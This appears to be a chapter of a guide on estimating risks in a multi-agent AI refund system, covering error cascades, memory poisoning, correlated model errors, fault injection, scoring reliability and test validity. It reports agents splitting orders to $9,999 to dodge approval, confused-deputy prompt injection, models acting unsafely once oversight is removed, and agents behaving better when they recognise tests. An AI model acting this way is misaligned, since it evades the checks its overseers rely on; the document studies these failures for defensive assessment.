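The interval runs from 48 to 184. If the average overpayment is £60, the expected loss is £6,000 a month, with a range of about £2,900 to £11,000.

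That range wrongly treats the £60 average as exact. The ten errors might be eight overpayments of £35 and two of £160, with the two larger ones making up more than half of the loss. A few more or fewer £160 errors would change the average considerably. The testers should also count refunds that the system wrongly refuses, and report them separately. Subtracting them from the overpayments would treat money wrongly withheld from customers as a saving.

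The retailer's earlier guess was 40 invented details a month at £90 each, or £3,600. The test covers all three types of error, so the retailer should widen that register entry or split it into three. Either way, the expected loss has risen by two-thirds, but the entry's matrix score is still 10 because the likelihood was already at the top level.

Counting wrong refunds also misses hallucinated decisions that happened to produce the right refund. Suppose the Decider invented a fact in six more of the 2,000 cases but still paid the correct amount. The rate of hallucinated decisions would then be 16 in 2,000, or 0.8%, although only ten of them cost money. The retailer should use the 0.5% rate of wrong refunds to estimate its losses and the 0.8% rate to judge how far it can trust the Decider's records.

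Approval breaches need a different calculation, because only some cases can produce one. The formula is:

failures a month = failure rate per exposed case × exposed cases a month

A random sample of 2,000 cases contains only about 200 refunds above £200. If the agents skip approval in 0.2% of such cases, there is a 67% chance that the sample will show no breach at all. The testers should therefore draw a separate sample from past refunds above £200. Suppose they run 1,500 of these and find three breaches. That is 0.2%, and with 2,000 such refunds a month:

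0.2% × 2,000 = 4 breaches a month

The interval is wide, from about one to 12. Applying the 0.2% rate to all 20,000 cases would give 40 a month, ten times too many, because 18,000 of them need no approval. The high-pressure cases also have to stay out of this sample. If the approver is away in 5% of real cases but in half of the test cases, the monthly figure will be too high.

Exposure also changes with policy. If the retailer lowered its threshold to £100 and 6,000 cases a month then needed approval, the same 0.2% would produce 12 breaches instead of four, even though people would be reviewing far more of the payments.

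Most breaches would cost little. If approvers normally reject 5% of requests and the average request is £350, four skipped approvals a month would lose the retailer about £70, because the other refunds were due anyway. The register's worst case is a misplaced decimal point that turns £350 into £35,000, with a guessed 3% chance of happening in a month. The retailer should give the two events separate entries. On its scale, the routine breach scores 5 for likelihood and 1 for impact.

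The test provides almost no evidence about the risk of the £35,000 payment. A decimal point could be misplaced in any of the 20,000 cases, so a 3% monthly chance is 0.00015% per case. Showing a rate that low would take about two million tests without a failure. The retailer would do better to have the payment tool block any amount that breaks the approval rule or exceeds the price of the order. The second condition is necessary because a £15 refund sent as £150 would stay below the threshold.

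Ordinary software gives the same answer to the same request, so a few well-chosen tests can check it. The tests should include single payments of £200.00 and £200.01, two payments of £100.01 on one order, an approval for the wrong order, a late approval, and two requests sent at the same moment. Testers need to repeat them whenever someone changes the payment tool.

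## Estimating how errors spread between agents

A test that counts wrong refunds treats each case as separate, so it can't show whether one mistake by the Reader will affect one refund or several hundred. To find out, the assessor has to follow an error from agent to agent within a case, and then from one case to the next. A severity score can't replace this work. OWASP's cascade example scores 9.4 under AIVSS, but that score doesn't include an estimate of how far the fault would spread.

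### How a small fault grows

The Australian Signals Directorate and its Five Eyes partners describe a system with separate agents for planning, retrieving information and carrying out the plan. A small coordination flaw makes the agents replan repeatedly and hand each other vague subtasks. Tool calls and messages pile up until the system runs short of resources. Some steps then fail, and agents produce hallucinated results that downstream agents accept as true. One agent then picks a malicious or badly configured outside tool, which sends harmful instructions back into the system and compromises another agent. The false information spreads because the agents trust each other's messages, and the attack reaches sensitive documents. No single bug explains the combined overload, errors and data leak.

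The scenario is invented and comes with no probabilities, but it links several of the ways in which a fault can spread.

Agents tend to accept each other's output as fact. *Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems*, a 2025 report from Australia's Gradient Institute, gives the example of a manufacturer whose forecasting agent misreads "10.5K units" on a bar chart as "105K units". A purchasing agent orders materials for 105,000 units, a planning agent rearranges the factory and books overtime, and a logistics agent reserves lorries and warehouses. Each later agent acts sensibly on the figure it receives, but none questions the tenfold jump.

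An error can also gain credibility as it passes between agents. In a case study in *Coordination as an Architectural Layer for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026), the later stages of a pipeline settled on a confident probability without checking whether the earlier evidence had any substance. In another case study, agents that criticised each other's work suppressed a correct minority view.

If agents share memory, an error in one case can affect later ones. For example, the Reader's false note about late deliveries can mislead the Decider weeks later.

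Feedback loops keep a problem going or make it worse. The Gradient Institute's report describes one agent that tries to keep products in stock and another that tries to free up cash. The cash agent delays orders, so the stock agent marks everything as critical. The cash agent then requires approval for orders above $10,000, and the stock agent splits its orders into purchases of $9,999. Both agents meet their own targets while the company loses money.

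Retries can overload a service that is only slow. If the Decider asks the Payer up to three times, the Payer calls the payment tool up to three times per request, and the tool contacts the bank up to three times per call, one refund can send the bank 27 requests when it is least able to handle them. *Silent Failure in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) cites a catalogue of 63 incidents in working systems that includes runaway loops and unlimited retries.

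An attacker who controls the Reader's summary can exploit the permissions delegated to the agents that act on it. The Directorate calls this the "confused deputy" pattern and warns that the logs will look legitimate, because a trusted agent took the action.

### Faults within a single case

Suppose the Reader introduces a fault in 2% of cases, the Decider in 0.5% and the Payer in 0.1%. The share of cases with at least one fault is:

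1 − (0.98 × 0.995 × 0.999) = 2.6%

That is about 520 of the 20,000 cases a month. If the Decider catches half of the Reader's faults, the Reader's effective rate falls to 1%, and the result becomes:

1 − (0.99 × 0.995 × 0.999) = 1.6%

About 320 cases a month would then contain a fault that the Decider had not caught. Not all of these faults would lead to a wrong refund. For example, the customer gets the same money if the Reader confuses a broken lid with a broken handle. The earlier test on past cases found wrong refunds in 0.5% of them, so roughly a third of the remaining faults would change the payment. If that test had found wrong refunds in 3% of cases, the assessor would know that the calculation had missed something, perhaps a fault that arises only when the agents work together.

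The calculation assumes that the agents' faults are independent and that the Decider catches every kind of fault at the same rate. *Biological Motifs for Agentic Control* (2026) makes similar assumptions when it derives a limit on error amplification for agents that work on separate parts of a task. With n such agents, the whole task fails at most n times as often as one agent does.

Real faults are likely to cluster, because a long and confusing email is hard for every agent. Clustering reduces the number of faulty cases, since two faults in one email produce only one faulty case. If every fault by the Decider and the Payer fell on a case that the Reader had already misread, only 2% of cases would contain a fault instead of 2.6%. But clustering also weakens the checks, because the Decider is most likely to fail on the cases where the Reader needs correcting.

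### When the checker makes the same mistake

The Decider may catch far fewer than half of the Reader's faults if both run on the same model. Suppose a customer writes that a parcel arrived on "03/05", meaning 3 May, and the Reader interprets this as 5 March. The Decider looks up the courier's record, finds "03/05" there too, and also interprets it as 5 March. The two dates match, so the Decider misses the error.

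*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) measured how often two models gave the same wrong answer when both were wrong. The rate was substantially higher for models from the same developer or with the same base architecture. It was also higher for more accurate models, so an upgrade could mean that each agent makes fewer mistakes but is less likely to catch the others' mistakes.

Switching one agent to another company's model only partly helps. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) found correlated errors between two different kinds of AI judge, and the pattern largely held for a judge from a second vendor. Agreement between models can therefore be misleading. *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models* (2026) notes that some methods for estimating errors typically assume independent mistakes and break down when models share errors.

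Suppose 60% of the Reader's faults come from weaknesses that the Decider shares, and the Decider misses all of these. If it still catches half of the others, it catches only 20% overall. The share of faulty cases rises from 1.6% to 2.2%, or from about 320 a month to 440.

The retailer can measure the overlap by giving the same 2,000 emails to both agents' models and comparing the errors. At a 2% error rate, each model would make about 40 mistakes. If the mistakes were independent, both models would be wrong on about one email. If both were wrong on 24, the retailer would know that the Decider is a poor check on the Reader.

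Engineers call this a common-cause failure, in which one cause defeats several parts that were supposed to back each other up. It also makes it less useful to run the Decider twice and send disagreements to a person. If a tenth of its 100 errors a month have a shared cause, both runs will be wrong in about ten cases a month, rather than one every two months.

The common cause can be the input instead of the model. Yu, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *From Local Errors to System Failures*, used three models from Alibaba's Qwen family to test six arrangements of agents on questions that require facts from several documents. A factual error in the agents' shared input lowered accuracy by an average of 16 to 27 percentage points, depending on the model, compared with about 2 to 4 points when only one agent received the error. The largest model was the most accurate without errors, but it still lost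 21 to 33 points when the shared input was wrong. For the retailer, a faulty feed of delivery dates may therefore do more damage than an occasional slip by one agent, however many agents check the result.

### Faults that pass from case to case

Suppose the Decider follows a false note in the long-term memory and then saves a note of its own, such as "late delivery, refunded in full". Later cases may read the new note and create more. If each affected case corrupts R later ones on average, the expected total, including the original case, is:

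1 + R + R² + R³ + … = 1 ÷ (1 − R)

At R = 0.8 the expected total is 5 cases, and at R = 0.95 it is 20. At R = 1 or more, the expected total grows without limit until someone stops the spread. R works like the reproduction number of an infectious disease, and *Reliability-Contagion Feasibility in LLM Multi-Agent Networks* (2026) applies the mathematics of epidemics to agent networks.

It helps to break R into parts that the retailer can measure. Suppose an affected case has a 40% chance of saving a false note, ten later cases read each note, and each of them has a 20% chance of following it:

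R = 0.4 × 10 × 0.2 = 0.8

If the retailer kept each note long enough for it to be read in 12 cases, R would rise to 0.96 and the expected total would rise from 5 cases to 25. A routine change to a storage setting could increase the damage fivefold. If notes expired after five readings, R would be 0.4 and the expected total would be under two cases.

Outcomes also vary widely around the average. Suppose the number of later cases that each error directly corrupts follows a Poisson distribution, the usual model for counts of random events. At R = 0.95, about 39% of false notes would then corrupt no later case, while about 2% would lead to more than 200 affected cases. Even at R = 1.2, about two-thirds of outbreaks would die out by chance, so a tester who planted three false notes and saw them all fade away would have learned very little.

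The formula assumes that R stays constant, that fresh cases never run out and that nobody intervenes. R may well rise as notes accumulate, because an agent has more reason to believe four notes that agree than a single note. But it must eventually fall, because the retailer has only 2,000 late-delivery cases a month to corrupt.

A note that agents read in every late-delivery case can cause damage without copying itself. The damage then depends on how long the note stays in place. The earlier estimate of £120,000 a month is £4,000 a day, so deleting the note after three days would limit the loss to £12,000.

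### Evidence from multi-agent systems

The best-known study of these failures is *Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?* by Cemri, Pan and colleagues (2025). They examined seven popular multi-agent frameworks, with six expert annotators, and found failure rates between 41% and 86.7%. Their classification, MAST, has 14 failure modes in three groups. According to *Silent Failure in LLM Agent Systems*, poor specification accounted for about 42% of failures, misalignment between agents for 37% and weak checking of results for 21%.

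The middle group matters most here because misunderstandings between agents cannot occur in a single-agent system. Checking was often superficial, even in systems that had an agent for it. When Cemri and colleagues added a check of the work against the overall goal, success improved by 15.6%. The failure rates are out of date because the models are from the period of GPT-4o and Claude 3.7. The shares also describe only how systems failed and don't measure how far each error spread.

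In *From Spark to Fire*, Xie, Zhu and colleagues (2026) tracked a single error through six frameworks. They planted a plausible but outdated notice about a change of data source in the instructions of the agent that starts the work, then counted the agents that relied on it. The error reached every agent in five of the six frameworks, including some with a reviewer. It moved step by step where agents were arranged in a chain, and reached almost every agent within three steps where they all shared their messages. The test probably exaggerates the danger of an ordinary hallucination, because agents give more weight to their own instructions than to another agent's claim.

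In both frameworks with a central coordinator, an error that began at the coordinator reached 100% of the agents. An error that began with an ordinary worker reached 9.7% of agents in one framework and 15.9% in the other. Waiting longer also left more work to correct. On average, the error had affected one round of work by the second step and 3.9 rounds by the sixth.

Xie and colleagues also derive a condition for an error to grow in its early stages:

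β × ρ > δ

β is the chance that an agent picks up the error from another agent's message in one round, and δ is the rate at which agents drop it. The spectral radius, ρ, measures how strongly the connections feed back into one another. In a group of six agents that all read each other's messages, ρ is 5. With the values the researchers fitted to a network of this type, β = 0.37 and δ = 0.025, βρ would be 1.85, which is 74 times δ.

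In a one-way chain, ρ is zero because nothing flows back, so the error cannot multiply. The chain can still be unsafe, because the error can reach the last agent, as it did in the tests. The three refund agents form a one-way chain within each case, but the long-term memory creates a loop by connecting the end of one case to the start of another.

Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *When Messages Go Wrong*, studied damaged messages instead of false beliefs. Across 100 tasks, they introduced 15,882 faults that made messages between agents go missing, arrive late or out of date, lose part of their content or change their meaning. With these faults, a simple chain of agents completed 3.3% of its tasks and a system with a supervisor completed 3.2%. A third design, which added a direct route from the agent that gathered the evidence to the agent that made the decision, completed 53.0%.

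That gap depends heavily on where the faults occurred. Five of the six types of fault in the main experiment affected the handover that the extra route bypasses. When a fault occurred before the routes divided, the extra route's advantage was below 0.7 percentage points. Redundancy helps only if the same fault cannot reach both routes. Switching to a better model rescued between 0.2% and 4.5% of failed runs, while adding the route rescued between 19.3% and 27.0%.

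Among failures with complete records, 20.7% were silent: the system carried on with no immediate sign of trouble. The share was 76.2% when messages had lost part of their content and zero when evidence never arrived. In one run, a checking agent accepted a message that lacked three required pieces of evidence. Similarly, the Decider would notice if the Reader sent no summary, but it might not notice if a summary lacked the delivery date. Ordinary software can catch this by rejecting a summary with an empty field.

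These results can't be used to estimate a spread rate for the refund system. *ValueFlow* (2026), which tracks how changes in values pass between agents, tried to predict this spread from each agent's susceptibility and a few simple facts about the network. The prediction left about 88% of the variation unexplained. In networks with a central agent, the correlation between prediction and result was slightly negative.

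### When extra agents reduce errors

Adding agents can also reduce errors, but the effect depends on the task. *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2025) compared single agents with four kinds of team in 260 configurations, giving each the same tools and a similar computing budget. On financial analysis, a team with a coordinator raised the average score from 0.349 to 0.631, which cut the error rate from 65% to 37%. On planning tasks in a simulated game, the teams did worse than a single agent, scoring between 0.170 and 0.346 compared with 0.568.

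Financial research is easy to divide between agents because one can read company filings while another searches the news. In the planning tasks, each step depended on the last, and the teams used much of their budget on messages. Teams also tended to do worse than a single agent on tasks where the single agent already succeeded more than 45% of the time. The refund process is sequential and mostly accurate, so a test would have to show that a fourth agent improves it. The study used GPT-5 generation models, and stronger models may benefit even less from working in teams.

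*Biological Motifs for Agentic Control* repeats Kim and colleagues' figures for error amplification, which are 17.2 times for agents that work independently and 4.4 times for those with a coordinator. Kim and colleagues estimated these figures from records of the agents' work, as a measure of the extra effort that poor coordination causes. Amplification measured by failed tasks was only about 1.1 to 1.3 times, so the larger figures are easy to misread. A 17-fold increase in failures would have been impossible on the planning tasks, where the single agent already failed 43% of the time.

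*Rethinking the Reliability of Multi-agent System* (2025) found that groups of language-model agents coped better with faulty members than groups of traditional software agents did, across several network shapes. But according to research cited in *Reliability-Contagion Feasibility in LLM Multi-Agent Networks*, debate between agents does not consistently beat a simple vote. Voting is also much less useful if all the agents share a weakness.

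### Fault injection

In fault injection, testers insert a known error at one point in the system, then track how far it spreads, how long it takes someone to notice and what stops it. They run each case twice, with and without the error, so that they don't blame the inserted error for a mistake the agents would have made anyway. *Observability and Fault Injection for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems in Software Engineering* (2026) describes a tool that can insert faults into messages between agents, calls to a model and calls to tools. The tool saves matching records of the two runs, but people still have to compare them.

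The retailer could alter one detail in the Reader's summary before the Decider sees it. The table gives invented results for 100 runs with each error.

| Error inserted in the summary | Decider catches it | Approver catches it | Wrong refund paid |
|---|---|---|---|
| A £40 kettle becomes a £400 one | 80 | 15 | 5 |
| A customer who changed her mind too late has a "faulty" toaster | 10 | 0 | 90 |
| The summary omits that the customer is keeping one of two lamps | 30 | 0 | 70 |

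The Decider catches 40% of the errors overall, but that average applies only if real errors come in the same mix as in the test. The Decider can check the price of a kettle against the order record, but the record does not show why a customer is unhappy, so it cannot check the Reader's claim about that. If most of the Reader's real errors concern the customer's reasons, the catch rate will be closer to 10%. The retailer could raise it by showing the Decider the relevant sentence of the email, though this would also expose the Decider to any instruction hidden there.

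Testers should record what happens at every step, because a good final result can hide an error. In one of the tests by Zhou and colleagues, the system with the extra route completed every task despite the inserted faults, but only because of that route. In 97.2% of runs, an agent had accepted incorrect evidence along the way.

In the same researchers' main test of safeguards, resending lost messages and suppressing duplicates rescued 67.9% of the failed runs. Checking the evidence and fetching it again rescued the other 32.1%, with no overlap. Fetching the evidence again worked only while an undamaged source remained. In the simple chain, it rescued all 18 runs when the fault affected only the first handover, and none when the fault also affected the replacement. If the Decider doubts a summary, it should therefore check the email or the courier's record, since asking the Reader for another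 copy may just repeat the error.

To estimate R, the testers can plant a false note in a copy of the memory, run a month of past cases in order, and repeat this with many separate notes. Suppose 30 notes each mislead one case directly, and 120 cases are affected in total. The other 90 picked up the error from an earlier case, so R is 90 ÷ 120, or 0.75. With so few cases, the true value could plausibly be between 0.6 and 0.9, which means an expected total of 2.5 to 10 affected cases per false note.

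Measuring the time to discovery requires people. The Gradient Institute's report suggests showing a manager the strange production plans caused by the misread chart and timing how long it takes to trace them to the original number. It also recommends calculating how much one wrong entry costs. The retailer could plant the note about late deliveries in the test copy and send the refunds team its usual reports without telling them what to look for. If the team needs three weeks to find it, the loss would be about £84,000. A daily report of the average refund for each type of claim might cut the search to a few days.

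Testing every combination of agents and errors would take too long. Yu and colleagues instead estimated how errors spread by measuring how each agent responded to errors in its input, then combining the results according to which agents pass work to which. About 100 measurements per agent gave fairly stable estimates. When the method ranked conditions by how far errors would spread, its ranking had an average correlation of 0.84 with the measured one, compared with 0.47 for a prediction that ignored intermediate steps. It predicted the size of the effect less reliably, so the retailer could use it to decide where to put a check but not to forecast losses.

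Even a careful simulation leaves things out, such as staff holidays or a sudden rush of complaints. The Gradient Institute's report therefore suggests multiplying a simulated failure rate, p, by a safety factor, n, which should be larger when the test is less realistic. With a factor of 3, the estimated share of cases with an uncaught fault would rise from 1.6% to 4.8%, or 960 cases a month. The factor of 3 is a judgement, and the register should show it separately from the measured rate so that the retailer can replace it with evidence from a small pilot.

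## Checking whether the scores are right

The retailer's register now holds matrix scores, AIVSS scores and estimates in pounds, and any of them can be wrong in several ways. Two assessors might score the same leak differently. A score might measure something other than the harm it is named for. A failure rate from the test copy might not hold once real customers write in. High-scoring entries might turn out to be no more dangerous than low-scoring ones. Each problem needs its own check, because a score can pass one check and fail another. For example, two assessors who misread a rule in the same way would agree on the wrong score.

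### Do assessors agree?

To measure inter-rater reliability, the retailer gives two assessors the same evidence and asks them to score the same entries separately. Suppose they rate the likelihood of 40 entries as low, medium or high:

| | Second assessor: low | Second assessor: medium | Second assessor: high | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First assessor: low | 16 | 3 | 1 | 20 |
| First assessor: medium | 4 | 5 | 1 | 10 |
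| First assessor: high | 0 | 2 | 8 | 10 |
| Total | 20 | 10 | 10 | 40 |

They agree on 29 entries, but some of that could be luck. Each of them called half the entries low, a quarter medium and a quarter high. If they had handed out those ratings at random, they would still have matched on about 15. Cohen's kappa is the share of the remaining 25 that they got beyond chance:

κ = (29 − 15) ÷ (40 − 15) = 0.56

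A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more than chance would produce. This version treats low against high as no worse than low against medium. Weighted kappa charges more for larger disagreements. With linear weights, a gap of one level costs one point and a gap of two levels costs two. The assessors' ten small disagreements and one large one cost 12 points, while random ratings would cost 35 on average:

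weighted κ = 1 − (12 ÷ 35) = 0.66

Quadratic weights charge four points for a gap of two levels. The costs become 14 and 55, and kappa rises to 0.75.

The same ratings can give a kappa of 0.56, 0.66 or 0.75 depending on the weights, so the retailer should choose the weights before it sees the ratings. In *Beyond Training* (2026), two raters scored seven mechanisms for governing AI, having committed to quadratic weights in advance. Their kappa was 0.74, compared with 0.63 under linear weights and 0.53 with none. One more matching rating would have raised the 0.74 to 0.87, so seven items are too few to rely on. Publishing the whole table of ratings, as above, lets readers calculate kappa with whichever weights they prefer.

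Kappa can also be low when assessors agree about almost everything. *Toward AI epidemiology* (2025) warns that this happens when most cases fall into one category. Suppose two assessors each rate 48 of 50 flaws High and two Medium, but choose different flaws for Medium. They agree on 46 flaws, or 92%, yet kappa is slightly below zero because chance alone would produce about the same agreement.

AIVSS puts most flaws in its top two bands. If nearly every flaw in a test is Critical, two assessors can give the same rating to almost all of them without showing that they can tell a Critical flaw from a High one. The retailer should therefore include some milder flaws in the test.

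### Why assessors disagree

Every AIVSS score starts from a CVSS score, and people who use CVSS can disagree about how to score the same flaw. In *Shedding Light on CVSS Scoring Inconsistencies* (2023), Wunder, Kurtz and colleagues asked 196 CVSS users to score four security flaws each with version 3.1. One question, called Scope, asks whether a flaw affects anything beyond the vulnerable component. For all five flaws on which the researchers compared answers, about 60% of participants said no and 40% said yes.

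Participants also changed their own scores over time. When 59 of them scored two of the same problems again nine months later, 68% changed a severity rating. Years of experience with CVSS made no measurable difference. Those who consulted the official documentation while scoring did better, but about 30% of participants had never read it. One participant chose an arbitrary answer because it produced the low score that seemed right.

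Wunder and colleagues picked questions that experienced scorers already argued about, so disagreement over an average flaw is probably smaller. CVSS version 4.0 has since replaced Scope with separate metrics for the impact on subsequent systems, but assessors still have to decide where the vulnerable system ends.

Other disagreements come from the evidence. In *A Deterministic and Auditable AI Security Risk Assessment Framework* (2026), two assessors rated the strength of security controls from 0 to 3. They gave the same rating in 18 of 30 cases and were within one level of each other in 29. They differed mostly where documents described a control but the assessors had no evidence they could inspect of it in operation. The retailer's approval rule was such a control when it existed only in writing. One assessor might give credit for the policy, while another might give none until the payment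 tool enforced it. The framework gives such cases the lower score, which is a sensible default.

More precise definitions will not resolve every dispute. *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback* (2026) had three experts rate the safety of AI in mental health. They agreed poorly on every factor and disagreed most on the items with the highest stakes. Their ratings differed consistently because they held different views on what role AI should have in such care. At the retailer, the customer data manager and the payments manager might understand a leak of 100 addresses in the same way and still disagree about how bad it is. Averaging a 2 and a 4 would hide that disagreement, and it would be better for a senior manager to settle it openly.

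A practical check has five steps:

1. Choose the entries and the weights before anyone scores.
2. Give both assessors the same evidence and written definitions, and keep them apart.
3. Save each person's ratings. The panel in *A Capability Framework for Evaluating Agentic AI Platforms in Regulated Enterprises* (2026) did not, so nobody could calculate its agreement afterwards.
4. Discuss every disagreement that would change a decision, and record whether it came from the definitions, the evidence or the assessors' values.
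5. Rewrite the unclear definitions and test them on entries that neither assessor has seen.

The retailer should also have each assessor rescore a few entries some months later, without seeing the old scores.

### When software suggests the score

*ARCvisor* (Foo, Khoo and Lee) describes a web tool that helps people without security training apply GovTech Singapore's ARC framework. The user fills in a form about the agent or links to its code. Language models then identify the agent's capabilities and suggest scores out of 5 for the likelihood and impact of each relevant risk. The user can correct these suggestions before exporting a report.

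In a small internal pilot, governance and engineering staff rated the tool an average of 4.8 out of 5 for usability and 4.4 for accuracy. All of them said it cut assessment time by more than half, although one found that it had missed a capability of his system. These results suggest that people will use the tool, but they do not show whether its scores are right, because participants judged accuracy by looking at suggestions the tool had already made. Foo and colleagues also hope the tool will make assessments more consistent, but the pilot did not measure agreement between assessors.

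Such a tool could raise agreement without improving accuracy. If it suggests a likelihood of 3 to both assessors and neither has a strong opinion, both may accept it. The retailer should ask people to score a sample of entries before they see the tool's suggestions. The retailer should also have two employees describe the refund system separately and compare the resulting reports, because a small difference in the descriptions could change the scores.

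In *AgentStripes*, Naik, Poudel and colleagues (2026) used language models to rate 30 publicly available agents on 40 capabilities, such as protecting secrets, and fixed rules to turn the ratings into maturity levels. When the models judged the same evidence again, 27 of the 30 levels stayed the same. When the selection of evidence changed, only 11 of 22 did. An assessor who just reran the models on the same evidence would not have seen how much the levels depended on which evidence was selected.

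### Does the score measure the harm it names?

A simple test is to change one fact about a risk and see whether the score changes as it should. The table shows this test applied to the retailer's impact scale and AIVSS.

| Change | Effect on the harm | Retailer's impact level | AIVSS score |
|---|---|---|---|
| A leak exposes 400,000 records instead of 4,000 | Greater | Rises from 4 to 5 | No change |
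| A false refund costs £500 instead of £5 | Greater | No change | No change |
| The bank can now cancel £15,000 of wrong refunds | Smaller | Falls from 3 to 2 | No change |
| Someone publishes a working attack on a theoretical flaw | None | No change | Rises |

Each scale has some use, but neither should replace the other. The impact level misses differences between small losses, and those differences matter if the losses happen often. AIVSS combines severity with how close attackers are to using the flaw. Before relying on the scores, the retailer can decide which of these shortcomings it can tolerate.

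*AURA-Eval* (Shang, Androna and colleagues, 2026) applied the same idea to agents' behaviour. The researchers began with 157 recorded runs in which ordinary work had led to a risk without an attacker. They stopped each recording at a critical moment, changed one feature of the situation and asked a model for its next thought and action. The features were how much harm the action itself did, how many people or things it affected, how vulnerable they were, how much else depended on them, whether anyone could intervene first, and whether the result was reversible. The researchers tested 20 models on the resulting 1,249 items.

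Removing oversight had a large effect. Of the 86 cases in which a model had acted safely in the original scenario, 45 (52.3%) became unsafe once nobody could review the action beforehand. In one scenario, models that had withheld customers' personal data from an outside party sent it once the user had authorised this in advance and become unavailable. Increasing the scale of an action turned 14 of 78 safe cases (17.9%) unsafe. Agents are inconsistent, so some of these cases might have changed on a rerun anyway, but that is unlikely to explain the gap between the two percentages.

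The result affects how the retailer scores autonomy. Removing an approval step takes away the person who would have caught an error, and it may also make the agent more likely to make one. In the earlier example, human approval cut the error rate on large refunds from 1% to 0.25%. Without the approver, the rate returns to 1% if the Decider's own error rate stays the same. If the Decider also becomes twice as error-prone, the rate is 2%, eight times the rate with approval. An assessor can find out which happens only by testing the agents with and without the approval step.

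Shang and colleagues also separated cases in which the agent could do the task safely from those in which it could not. The leading models acted unsafely in 5% to 7% of the first kind and 27% to 40% of the second, so the same model would score much better on a test set made up mostly of the first kind. The retailer should report the two rates separately, along with how often each kind of case comes up in its own work.

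### Checking the model that does the judging

Language models labelled the actions in AURA-Eval as safe or unsafe, so those rates depend on the judges as well as the agents. Three people also labelled a sample of the same outputs. The panel of five model judges matched the human label on safety in 66 of 84 cases (78.6%). When all five judges agreed, the match rate rose to 97.4%. The people matched one another in 88.9% of comparisons, a realistic ceiling for any judge. The sample included cases that had split the panel, so it may have been harder than the benchmark as a whole.

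Judges might also favour models from their own developer. Shang and colleagues tested for this by replacing the judge made by the same developer as the model under test. The share of safe ratings changed by at most two percentage points, too little to explain the differences between groups of models.

Results for one task may not hold for another, so a model judge that can recognise a dangerous action may still be poor at grading a refund decision. *Trace2Eval* (2026) compared a model judge with experts who graded the work of coding agents. Averaged across several aspects of quality, agreement (kappa) was 0.34 between two experts and 0.14 between the model and the experts.

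Even an accurate judge can badly distort the rate of a rare failure. Suppose a judge catches 90% of wrong refunds and wrongly flags 5% of correct ones. In 2,000 cases with ten wrong refunds, it would flag nine of those ten and about 100 correct refunds. The apparent error rate would be 5.4%, compared with a true rate of 0.5%. If the retailer knows how often the judge errs, it can correct the figure:

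true rate = (apparent rate − false alarm rate) ÷ (detection rate − false alarm rate)

With the unrounded apparent rate of 5.425%, this gives (5.425% − 5%) ÷ (90% − 5%) = 0.5%. But if the retailer had measured the false alarm rate as 4.5% instead of 5%, it would have got 1.1%, more than double the true rate. For rare failures, it is safer to have a person check every flagged case and a random sample of the rest.

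### A score with the wrong name

*Tail-risk-aware Agent Safety* (Pan, Tian and colleagues, 2026) presents TAS, a system that scores each step an agent proposes and blocks those that look too dangerous. TAS samples 200 possible results of the step, takes a weighted average of the worst 5% and compares it with what remains of the task's risk budget. Focusing on the worst results is sound because an ordinary average can hide a rare disaster.

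The costs, however, are points on a scale that the researchers designed. Some of the points come from rules that look for words such as "search" or "payment", for personal data and for recipients outside the company. The rest come from a language model's ratings. The rules don't depend on the size of a payment, so they would give a £5 refund and a £500 refund the same cost. When Pan and colleagues checked whether TAS reduced extreme risks, they measured those risks with the same scorer that TAS uses to block them. Their check shows that TAS reduces risk as measured by its own scorer, but not that it prevents the largest losses.

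The independent evidence comes from AgentDojo, the benchmark of prompt injection attacks. Pan and colleagues report these results as false positives (harmless cases flagged as risky) and false negatives (risky cases missed). The table shows four of the seven methods, all tested with GPT-4o.

| Method | Reported false positives | Reported false negatives |
|---|---|---|
| TAS | 36.7% | 3.9% |
| Default | 43.3% | 47.5% |
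| Firewalls | 47.2% | 12.7% |
| AgentSentinel | 89.8% | 5.0% |

The default agent has no defence and flags nothing, so it cannot have wrongly flagged 43.3% of harmless cases. The figures make sense only if the columns are renamed. For all seven methods, the first column equals 100% minus the task completion rate given elsewhere in the paper, and the second equals the attack success rate. The default agent therefore failed to complete 43.3% of its tasks, and 47.5% of attacks on it succeeded.

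TAS still did well, since it stopped most attacks and the agent completed slightly more tasks with it than without it. AgentSentinel shows the trade-off more clearly, because it blocked nearly as many attacks but left about 90% of tasks unfinished. People can plan badly if a metric is misnamed. A retailer that took 36.7% as a false alarm rate would expect TAS to stop about 7,300 of its 20,000 cases a month and might hire staff to review them, when most of those cases might be refunds that the model could not complete even without TAS.

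The retailer can avoid such mistakes by checking what each rate counts in its numerator and denominator. A false alarm rate should be the number of honest cases the safeguard stopped, divided by the total number of honest cases. If the rate stays above zero with the safeguard switched off, it is measuring something else.

### Do test results carry over to real use?

Early tests of agents often used no real tools. ToolEmu, from 2024, used a language model to imitate the tools, so an agent could make a disastrous payment without moving real money. Some of its recorded runs later went into the collection behind AURA-Eval. Testing with imitated tools is safe, needs few resources, and can cover tools nobody has built yet. *AgentCanary* instead runs agents in working software, where their commands have real effects inside a closed environment.

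Simulated tools can bias a test in either direction. A model that imitates the payment service may accept a badly formed request that the real service would reject, which makes the agent look more dangerous than it is. It may also always answer instantly, so the test misses that the Payer sends a refund twice after a timeout. AURA-Eval is even less realistic, because the model under test writes only one action. Shang and colleagues note that the benchmark cannot show how mistakes build up over a full run.

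Direct comparisons of the same agents on simulated and real tools are hard to find, so the retailer has to measure the difference itself. It could run 1,000 past cases through a simulation and then through the test copy, which uses the real payment software but no real money. If 12 cases fail only in the copy and three fail only in the simulation, the simulation is missing a type of fault, which the 12 cases will probably reveal.

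An agent can also behave differently when it recognises a test. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners warn that agents may change their behaviour to get good results under evaluation, and link this to designers optimising them for key tests. A customer called "Test User 7" or an inbox that receives 40 attacks in an hour could reveal to the agent that it is being tested.

If an agent behaves better when it recognises a test, the measured failure rate will be too low. Let r be the share of test runs that the agent recognises, and suppose it never misbehaves in those. Then:

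measured rate = (1 − r) × real rate

In the retailer's test, the agents skipped approval in 0.2% of large refunds, which implies four breaches a month. If they recognised 60% of the test cases, the real rate would be 0.2% ÷ 0.4 = 0.5%, or ten breaches a month. Running more of the same tests would only give a more precise estimate of the wrong rate. In a test for data leaks, 3,000 attempts without a leak normally give an upper bound of 0.1% on the leak rate, but if the agent recognised 90% of them, only 300 would count and the bound would be 1%.

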